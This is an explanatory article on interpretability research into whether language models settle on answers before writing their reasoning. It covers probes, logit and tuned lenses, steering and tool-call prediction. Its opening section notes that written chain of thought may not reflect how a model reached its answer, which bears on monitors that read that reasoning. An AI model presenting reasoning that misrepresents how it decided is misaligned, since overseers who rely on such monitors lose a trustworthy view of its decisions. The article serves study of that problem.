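# Internal answer commitment in language models before output and before written reasoning

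## What it means for a model to settle on an answer early

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers who record the numbers inside a model while it runs can often predict its answer before the model writes it, and sometimes before it writes any reasoning. It is less clear whether the model has in some sense already settled on an answer by then, or whether the numbers only contain enough information for an outsider to make a good guess.

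Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used models' internal states to predict their final answers to sports questions before the models had written any reasoning. The predictions were fairly accurate for some models and very accurate for others. One of the prompts asks whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible or implausible. It is plausible, because Mbappé is a footballer and going in studs up means making a dangerous tackle with the sole of the boot showing. The prompt tells the model to reason in writing before choosing, and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The predictions used the internal state at that last colon, when the model had read the whole question but written nothing. Cox and colleagues don't give a separate result for the Mbappé sentence.

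The timing matters because people treat written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer, and that account may be wrong if the model settled on the answer before the reasoning began. Monitoring systems in which one language model inspects another's reasoning and flags what it finds, like those discussed in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), also treat the reasoning this way.

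### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the mid-sized model Llama-3.1-8B) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a useful way to picture this. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. Leaving aside some rescaling, if x₀ is the starting vector and uₖ is what layer k adds, then after n layers the stream holds

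x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Layers also copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the colon can contain information about Mbappé and tackles, which the prompt mentioned several lines earlier.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws its next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs all its layers again at the new position.

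A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. The models that Cox and colleagues questioned about sport write a short one because the prompt asks for it and supplies four worked examples. Reasoning models write a long one without being asked, because their developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) or by distillation (imitating another model's output). Many put special markers around it, which lets researchers separate the reasoning cleanly from the answer, as in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026).

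### How a probe forecasts the answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers that arise inside it as it runs. Here the thing to predict is usually the final answer. For the sports questions, Cox and colleagues built about the simplest probe there is. They let the model answer 500 practice questions, reasoning included, and noted whether it ended on "yes, plausible" or "no, implausible". Then they went back to the vectors at the colon, averaged those that had led to a yes, averaged those that had led to a no, and subtracted:

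w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The result, w, is a direction in the residual stream. For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between w and the vector at the colon, and a high score predicts a yes. The method doesn't use the correct answers, so the probe predicts what the model will answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Researchers often grade such forecasts by AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly picked question that the model ends up answering yes gets a higher score than a randomly picked question that it ends up answering no. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probes for the five models that Cox and colleagues tested on sports had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96. An AUC of 0.96 means that about 96 in 100 such pairs are ordered correctly, not that 96% of individual forecasts are right. AUC also doesn't measure how confident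 the model itself is.

### Early in depth and early in time

A language model processes each token position through a series of layers, so an answer can be early in two ways. It is early in depth if a probe can find it at an intermediate layer, while the model is still computing a single token. It can also be early in time, which means a probe can find it at a token position before the one where the model writes the answer, possibly hundreds of tokens earlier.

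Only earliness in time bears directly on whether the written reasoning affected the answer. The model writes nothing between layer 20 and layer 32 at a single position, so an answer that appears at layer 20 instead of layer 32 does not come before any more of the text. When a model answers "What is the capital of France?" in one word, it writes no reasoning, so the answer can be early only in depth once the model starts producing that word.

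A model can settle on an answer early in its chain of thought, but only in its later layers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as it worked through MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall. The probes could predict the model's final answer with high accuracy from the very start of the chain of thought, but only in the second half of the layers.

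Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found something closer to the opposite. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 32 layers, synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, but it was right 86% of the time one token before. In a related test on the same puzzles, they placed probes just before the model named a wrong candidate in passing and tried to predict which name was coming. The probes failed at layer 16 but were right 91% of the time at layer 20, with more than a third of the layers still to run. A word can therefore become predictable only shortly before the model writes it and still be predictable well before the last layer.

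### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a probe at the colon of the Mbappé prompt predicts the answer "plausible", and the model then reasons its way to that answer. An observer might conclude any of the following, listed from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. The answer is decodable at the colon. Some probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model makes any use of the information.
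2. The model's preference is stable from the colon onwards. If researchers cut in there, or after any later sentence, and made the model answer at once, it would choose "plausible" every time.
3. The state at the colon causes the answer. Had that state been different in the right way, the model would have ended on "implausible".
4. The state at the colon is a judgement. The model has by then taken it to be true that the sentence is plausible, and the question is closed.

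It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and each step needs evidence of its own.

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. The vector at the colon might hold only the relevant facts, such as that a man plays football and that a phrase comes from football. A probe trained on hundreds of finished cases can learn which answer such facts usually lead to, even if the model has not yet combined them and would answer differently when stopped. Something like this seems to happen in Gemma 2 9B, one of the five models. The probe's AUC on its sports answers was 0.96, but the model often changed those answers when it could not reason first. Cox and colleagues took 50 sports questions that it had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis and made it answer immediately. It changed its answer in 52% of them, about the rate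 expected from random guessing on a two-way question. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the ellipsis is an unusual input for a model whose worked examples all contain reasoning.

The same model got 77.8% of sports questions right when the prompt asked for bare answers throughout, so the format probably accounts for part of the effect. That score is still well below the 89.0% it reached with reasoning.

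An early answer can also disappear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on algorithmic tasks, models could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, lost it partway through the reasoning, and settled on it for good only near the end. The paper describes the early information as "available to a diagnostic", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has settled on an answer.

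Stability therefore has to be defined by what happens at later checkpoints. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) strictly defines it as starting at the first checkpoint where an option becomes the model's top choice and stays on top at every later checkpoint. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also track confidence, and they find that models form intermediate guesses with some confidence and later drop them. Researchers usually use "commitment" to mean that the model's preferred answer matches its eventual answer with high confidence and no longer changes. The term refers to a measurement rather than a mental act, and researchers can make that measurement only in retrospect, because no snapshot can show that a preference will not change again. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action switched six times on average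 before it stopped changing.

A preference that stays stable while a model writes its own reasoning might still change if someone else edits that reasoning. When Cox and colleagues edited the models' own reasoning about sports so that it implied the opposite verdict, between 16% and 54% of the answers changed, depending on the model.

Even if the preference for "plausible" holds from the colon to the end, it may not be what produces the answer. The model could work out its verdict from the sentences it has just written about Mbappé and tackling, and reach the same answer because both the early preference and those sentences come from the same prompt. To find out, researchers have to alter the preference and see whether the answer changes. The common method is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes.

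Cox and colleagues used a probe to predict a reasoning model's answers to questions about anachronisms (one sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima). The model was GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9, but steering along its direction flipped hardly more answers than equally strong steering in unrelated directions. They did not test whether the model's preference was stable, so the result shows only that a probe can predict an answer even when steering along its direction has little effect. They acknowledge that their steering method may be too crude for reasoning models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), on a quite different task, also finds that what probes can read in early layers differs from what interventions there can change, and concludes that the two need separate tests.

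An item on the list does not always imply the ones before it. A state at the colon could push the model towards "plausible" but be outweighed by something in the later text. The state would then have a causal influence even though the model had no stable preference.

In the five models without reasoning training, steering often flipped answers, which suggests that the state at the colon helps cause the verdict. That state may still not be a judgement. Cox and colleagues doubt that their probes detect anything like "my answer is A". They think the probes more likely detect general concepts, such as "implausible", whose presence in context is enough to determine the answer. With the Mbappé prompt, the probes might detect only that a footballer's name fits a football phrase. That fit could tip the model towards "plausible" without the model having judged whether the sentence is plausible. Philosophers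 generally hold that representing a proposition is not enough for judging it, even if the representation has effects.

Researchers in this field tend to use terms that assume a model has already settled on an answer if a probe can predict it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool before it produced its first reasoning token, and could often change the outcome by steering the model. They call these "early-encoded decisions". Boppana and colleagues use probes and forced answers to identify what they call a model's "belief". Han and colleagues object to inferring a decision from a successful probe, partly because a probe applied in the middle of a chain of thought may detect the candidate answer the model is about to name next, which may not be its final answer.

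## How an answer takes shape across the layers

A language model normally converts its internal vector into a next-token prediction only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there. Researchers can do this at every layer to see where the eventual answer first becomes the top prediction and whether it stays there. The method is named after "logits", the scores that the output matrix produces.

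The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The blogger found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards its final one, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023).

### The logit lens

Let hₖ be the residual stream at one token position after layer k, and let W be the output matrix. The lens works in three steps.

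1. Normalise hₖ, which means rescaling its numbers to a standard size. The model does the same before it produces its output.
2. Multiply the result by W to get the token scores.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

In symbols,

pₖ = softmax(W · norm(hₖ)).

This is the model's actual output at the last layer, but at an earlier layer it leaves out what the remaining layers would add to the residual stream.

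A made-up model shows the arithmetic. It has four layers, its vectors contain two numbers, and it knows three words. Its task is to continue "The capital of France is". Suppose that normalising a vector means dividing it by its length, and that W scores a normalised vector (a, b) like this:

- "the": 5a
- "Lyon": 3a + 4b
- "Paris": −3a + 4b

After layer 2 the stream holds (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 3 for "the", 5 for "Lyon" and 1.4 for "Paris". Raising e to those powers gives about 20, 148 and 4, so the lens assigns "Lyon" a probability of 86%. Repeating these steps at the other layers fills in the table.

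| Layer | Vector | Normalised | "the" | "Lyon" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 11.6% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 1) | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | (−6, 8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.0% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

The model answers "Paris". Across the layers, the lens shows a common word first, then the wrong city, then a tie, and "Paris" only at the end.

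### Correcting the lens

The logit lens relies on intermediate vectors already being in the format that the output matrix takes as input, but in many models they aren't. Belrose and colleagues found that in the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the token that the model had last read.

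The lens is also statistically biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does, and others less. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between the two averages at around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

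Belrose and colleagues conclude from this bias that the logit lens's successive predictions cannot be read as a belief updating on evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an onlooker could predict beforehand, because the agent could already have made the change. An onlooker who knows the logit lens's bias can predict which way its predictions will move.

Their remedy is the tuned lens, which adjusts the vector before decoding it:

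pₖ = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)).

Each layer has its own matrix Aₖ and its own vector bₖ. The matrix translates from the format of layer k into the format of the last layer. The vector stands in for whatever the remaining layers add on average, which the plain lens treats as zero. Researchers learn both from ordinary text by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final output p and the lens's prediction q:

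KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The training never uses correct answers, only the model's own output, so it gives the lens no reason to learn facts that the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much less bias than the plain one and predicted the next token better.

In the made-up model, the stream changes from (3, 4) after layer 2 to (−6, 8) after layer 4, so the last two layers add (−9, 4). If they added exactly that on every text, a tuned lens would learn to add (−9, 4) as its correction and would show "Paris" at 97.3% after layer 2. That would be fair, since the last two layers would contribute nothing specific to the question. If they instead added roughly (−9, 4) on most texts about capitals but something else on a few, the tuned lens would still lean towards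 "Paris" after layer 2, but it would be predicting computation the model had not yet done.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that the tuned lens's learned correction may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that look like the final output. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the plain lens does. An answer that appears early under a tuned lens is therefore weaker evidence of early settling than it seems. Because training pushes the lens to show the final answer as early as it can, a late appearance is more informative.

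### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer as each model predicted what came next.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, such as "the" and "of". Those ten make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top-ranked tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

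Whether the early tokens are the model's guesses depends on how reliable the lens is. Common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens, but rare tokens dominate them under the plain logit lens. Gupta and colleagues attribute the logit lens result to its failure to decode those layers. They also tested whether training had biased the tuned lens toward common words. When they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of a thousand, "the" was still its second most frequent prediction in early layers.

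That makes a training artefact less likely. However, any good predictor would also fall back on common words when a vector contains little about the context. The early predictions may therefore show only that the vector does not yet contain this information. Either way, the top token in an early layer is a poor guide to the answer.

The layer at which a prediction appears also depends on the kind of word. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a word such as "the", it first ranked first among the candidates around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20.

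In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the later tokens tend to emerge at earlier layers. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token needs the most computation because it largely determines the rest. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The first distinctive token is therefore the one to examine with a lens, since later tokens will seem to have settled early whatever the question.

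### When the model picks an option

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can study how a model works out what kind of answer is required separately from how it picks one. Gupta and colleagues tested the four models on MMLU, where the answer is A, B, C or D, and on three tasks with verbal labels, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples.

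In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking within about the first half of the layers, but the lens did not yet show a settled choice among them. On MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some lean towards A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, even though many of the reviews were negative. The other models behaved similarly. This evidence indicates that the models choose an answer in the late layers, well after they have narrowed the candidates to the valid options.

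Gupta and colleagues then tested the two phases without a lens, using activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They copied the vector at the answer position from a film-review question into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

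The experiment confirms that the set of possible answers becomes fixed partway through the network. It does not show when the model picks one of them, because Gupta and colleagues counted "positive" and "negative" as the same outcome. The evidence for a late choice still comes from the lens, and mostly from averages over many questions, which could hide questions where the model chose early.

Gupta and colleagues used the lens to define a transition layer, the first layer where the permitted options fill the top places, for example where A, B, C and D are the top four tokens. This layer matched the patching results in three of the models. In Llama3-8B, it came after the patching showed that the model had already entered the second phase, because near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter took up places near the top.

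A further reason for caution is that a model could pick an option before it looks up the letter that labels it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used easy school science questions and a trivial task in which the model has to give the colour of an object after the prompt has stated it.

The researchers first trained probes on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. Probes trained on the science questions also worked on the colour task, where they ranked the options perfectly from the middle layers onwards. This suggests the model assesses each option while reading it.

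They then trained probes to predict which of the four options the model would choose, using vectors from either the line break after the last option or the "Answer: (" that follows it. The choice was already decodable in the middle layers at the line break, but only in the later layers at "Answer: (".

To find out what the probes had picked up, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order, so the second option might now be labeled D. At the line break, the probes could still identify the winning option's position in the list but failed completely to identify its new letter. At "Answer: (", by the late layers, the probes could identify the letter but no longer the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and later attach a letter to it, and they report that interventions along the probe directions support this account.

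*When Models Decide and When They Bind* suggests another explanation for the late switching between letters that Gupta and colleagues observed. The later layers may have been retrieving the label of an option that the model had already chosen. Gupta and colleagues applied their lens at the final position, and it could show only letters, so it would have missed a choice represented as "the second option" at an earlier token. However, the two studies used different models, and the easy questions that Wong and colleagues used may allow an earlier choice than MMLU does.

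Other work on how models answer multiple-choice questions also separates the option from its letter. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between token positions. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads", which attend from the final position to the text of the options and copy the identity of one of them to that position. It contrasts these with the "correct letter heads" that Lieberum and colleagues found in 2023 in DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Those heads attend to the labels instead, and they act late, after the model has selected an option.

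A choice that appears only in the late layers at the final token may have been made at an earlier token. The middle layers at one token can settle the choice, and attention heads can then carry it to the late layers at a later token. In Wong and colleagues' prompts, the two tokens are only a few positions apart.

### Correct answers that do not survive

A model can favour one answer in its middle layers and output another. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing either correctly or incorrectly labelled examples, and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged at what the paper calls a "critical layer", after which accuracy fell steadily for prompts with incorrect examples, a decline it calls "overthinking". The researchers traced part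 of this decline to attention heads in the late layers that copied false information from the examples, and disabling those heads reduced the effect.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a starker case in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers. When the examples in the prompt had misleading labels, the logit lens showed the correct answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but never at layer 14. Someone who stopped at layer 11 would have wrongly concluded that the model was going to write the correct answer.

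Lens accuracy in the control condition also started near 100% and dropped to 49% by layer 14, so misleading labels explain only part of the fall. Comparing the conditions is still informative because both used the same lens. The paper also supports the comparison with activation patching, which does not depend on a lens. Patching five layers closed 89.2% of the gap between the conditions.

Sometimes a late reversal is what the user wants. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire. In the 28-layer model it studied, the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability until about layer 22. When the model avoided the word, the word's probability rose to a substantial peak around layer 25 and then fell, but when the model failed, the probability kept rising.

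In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models letter-counting prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than random guessing. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, nearly always answered 1.

Yet probes trained on the vector at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues then found that the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one widened sharply at the end of the network. The final layer raised the probability of the stock answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the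 correct count, but components in the last layers then suppress it.

The evidence doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe could succeed by detecting how the word is spelled, even if the model had not counted the letter. The probes were also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy there stayed below 80%.

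The evidence for suppression has a similar weakness. Datta and colleagues measured the gap only on prompts the model got wrong, so the wrong answer was bound to be ahead by the last layer. A widening gap can mean the correct answer lost probability, or only that the wrong one gained it. Patching gives some independent support, because one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made performance worse when it received activations from the run with the intended prompt. The safest reading is that the information needed for a correct count was present but did not determine the answer. The evidence does not show that the model had the correct answer and dropped it.

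The cases with misleading examples are stronger evidence because the lens itself showed the correct answer in the middle layers. That answer was an intermediate stage in the computation, and later layers could still replace it.

### Measuring where a prediction settles

If intermediate predictions can change, researchers need a rule for when one has stopped changing. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose one and apply it to reasoning models. For every token that a model writes, they use the logit lens to get the prediction at each layer, and then measure how far it is from the final prediction. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

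Dₖ = H((pₖ + pₙ)/2) − ½H(pₖ) − ½H(pₙ),

where pₙ is the final distribution and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Dₖ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, measured in bits, can reach at most 1. The token's settling depth is the first layer at which Dₖ drops to 0.5 or below.

In the made-up model, the four distances are about 0.95, 0.83, 0.25 and 0 bits, so the token settles at layer 3. But "Lyon" and "Paris" are tied at that layer. A token can therefore count as settled under a threshold on the whole distribution before the eventual answer ranks above the alternatives in the lens output.

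The rule also ignores later reversals. Chen and colleagues describe it as strict, but they apply it to the smallest distance reached so far, so a token counts as settled once the distance falls below the threshold, even if it rises again in later layers. If the distances were 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0, the token would count as settled at layer 2, despite the rise at layer 3. A stricter rule would pick the first layer from which the distance stays below the threshold to the end, which here is layer 4. The choice of rule could matter a great deal in a case like *In-Context Fixation*, where a mid-network answer disappears. It made little difference in the Wikipedia and fact-recall tests that Gupta and colleagues ran, where the overall pattern was similar for the first and last times a token crossed a given rank.

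Chen and colleagues call a token "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. They calculated the share of such tokens in responses from eight versions of reasoning models to three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They then sorted the responses into five groups by that share. The correlation between the share and the groups' average accuracy averaged 0.687. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

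A correlation between five group averages can easily be much larger than one between individual answers, and the results varied widely. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the correlation was −0.657. The share of deep-thinking tokens may also partly reflect a response's content. In an example from Chen and colleagues, function words and stock phrases settle early, while the tokens after an operator such as "+" or "=" settle late. A response with more calculation would then score higher, regardless of what the model was doing internally.

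In the same example, the answer to the problem is 13. When the model first writes "13", the token settles deep in the network, but on later mentions it appears in earlier and earlier layers. This would make sense if the model has to work the number out the first time and can copy it from its own text afterwards. However, this is a single example, and a token may also settle late because the last layers are converting an answer that already existed in another form into words, as with the letters in multiple-choice questions.

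### What a lens leaves out

Like a probe, a lens can detect information in a vector that the model doesn't use, and Barez and colleagues make this point about both the logit lens and the tuned lens. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, notes that the top token can mislead because later layers may overwrite it and because information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

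Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's predictions, then removed those directions from the model's own vectors. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens and the model rely on similar features in general. The result does not establish that the model uses any particular answer the lens displays.

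Both lenses are also limited to single tokens. If "New" ranks highest, the model's answer may be New York or New Delhi. A lens can't directly show something that has no token of its own, such as "the second option in the list".

The newer Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues credit to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), tries to get closer to what a vector does. It estimates how a small change to the vector at one layer would alter the last layer's vectors, both at the same token position and at all later ones. Averaging those effects over many prompts gives a matrix Jₖ for each layer, and the lens decodes the vector with it:

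pₖ = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ)).

The result shows which words the vector would tend to promote, including words later in the text. The method still handles only single tokens, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Because Jₖ is an average over prompts, it describes what such a vector usually does. A researcher would have to intervene to learn what the vector did in a particular case.

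For answers that come after written reasoning, the plain and tuned lenses have a more basic limitation because they predict the very next token. At the colon of the prompt about Kylian Mbappé, the next token is the first word of the reasoning, perhaps "Kylian", and the model's verdict on whether the sentence is plausible comes many tokens later. A lens at the colon would mostly show how the reasoning begins, even if the verdict were fully decodable from the same vector. Researchers have to train a probe on the verdict itself to look for it there.

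## Decoding the answer before any reasoning is written

Cox and colleagues trained such probes on four sets of 1,000 yes/no questions each. Besides the sports questions, the sets cover whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action such as "keeping things clean" is appropriate, and whether a statement fits a short description. The last set, Logical Deduction, includes a puzzle about three books on a shelf. The blue book is to the right of the orange one, the orange one is to the right of the black one, and the question is whether the black book is the leftmost.

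The five models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. For each model and task, the researchers used 500 questions to build the probe and the other 500 to test it. They recorded the residual stream at the pre-reasoning position, the last prompt token before the chain of thought (here, the colon). At each layer they built the probe described earlier, the difference between the average vectors for yes and no answers.

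Such a probe has almost nothing to tune, so it has little capacity to overfit. Cox and colleagues also shuffled whether option (A) or option (B) meant yes, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a bias towards one letter. However, they chose the best layer by its score on the test questions, which probably inflates the results slightly.

| AUC of the best probe | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logical Deduction |
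|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Average gain in accuracy from written reasoning (percentage points) | +1.2 | −0.2 | +9.4 | +9.7 |

The probes do worst on Logical Deduction, where written reasoning helps most. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that the models compute those answers while they write. This fits the idea that a probe can find an answer early only if the model can reach it without writing. The highest probe scores come from questions that the models answered about as well without any reasoning, which limits how far those scores generalise.

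The relation is only rough. Written reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on Logical Deduction, yet the sports probes were far better. Within Logical Deduction, the relation reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. One possible reason is that the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness. A weak model that is partly guessing may answer the same question differently on another run, and a probe applied before the answer is sampled cannot predict that variation.

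A weak probe also doesn't prove that the model lacks an answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the two smaller Qwen models kept all 50 of the correct Logical Deduction answers tested, although their probes had AUCs of only about 0.7. The models may have worked out the answer in the few tokens between the colon and the verdict, or the answer may already have been present at the colon in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

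### The model's answer or the correct one

A probe that seems to predict the model's answers might instead be detecting the correct answers, since the two usually coincide. The cleanest check would be to score the probe only on questions the model got wrong. Cox and colleagues don't report that score, but their accuracy figures allow an indirect check.

Suppose a probe perfectly separated questions whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, but had no other information about what the model would answer. Let a be the model's accuracy, and assume that its yes and no answers are equally likely to be correct. The AUC compares pairs of questions, each made up of one that the model answers yes and one that it answers no.

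- The model is right about both questions with probability a², and the probe then always ranks them correctly.
- It is right about exactly one with probability 2a(1 − a). Both questions then have the same correct answer, so the ranking is a coin flip.
- It is wrong about both with probability (1 − a)², and the probe then always ranks them the wrong way round.

Adding these up gives

AUC = a² + ½ · 2a(1 − a) = a.

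A probe that detected only the correct answer would therefore have an AUC about equal to the model's accuracy. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right 67.2% of the time after reasoning, but its probe had an AUC of 0.988. On the social questions, the models' accuracies ranged from 81% to 89%, and every AUC was above 0.99. Unless the researchers counted many responses they couldn't parse as errors, these probes must predict the models' wrong answers as well as their right ones.

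On sports, the AUC also exceeds the accuracy for all five models, though only slightly for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On Logical Deduction, the AUC is below the accuracy for the three models that did best. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had an AUC of 0.878 and an accuracy of 89.6%. Those figures don't rule out a probe that detects traces of the correct answer.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

None of these five is a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues repeated the test on one that is, GPT-OSS 20B, and found considerably lower AUCs on every task except anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the computation that determines the answer during the chain of thought.

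Reasoning models can still show strong early signals for other choices. Esakkiraja and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of tools (outside programs such as a weather lookup). The model could call a tool or reply in text. Their main benchmark was Nvidia's When2Call, which has nearly 4,000 examples. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of them. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. For a second benchmark, they combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with requests that an available tool can handle and one with requests that no available tool fits.

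Their probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

Here training sets the weights w using examples labelled by what the model did. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate probes at about every fourth layer and at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the decision itself. They tested each probe on examples left out of its training.

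Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. GPT-OSS 20B also gave strong early signals on tool calls, although its early signals on most yes/no questions were weak.

The scores then dropped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and climbed to nearly 1 by its end. They could drop even if the model had not become undecided. Every prompt ends in much the same way, but the token at the 5% point differs from case to case, and its vector also has to help predict the next word. Later tokens can still use information from earlier positions. Forecasts from before the reasoning agreed with those from its end more than 80% of the time. The late forecasts matched the model's decisions almost perfectly, so the early ones were wrong in up to a fifth of cases.

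The main results include no comparison with a classifier that sees only the text of the request and the tools, though that text alone could reveal a lot about the decision. Some When2Call examples have an empty tool list, so a probe could predict that no call is coming just by detecting the empty list. In the BFCL set, requests with a suitable tool come from different sources than requests without one, so a probe might succeed partly by telling the sources apart. The state before reasoning clearly contains information that predicts the decision, but that information could be little more than whether a suitable tool is on the list.

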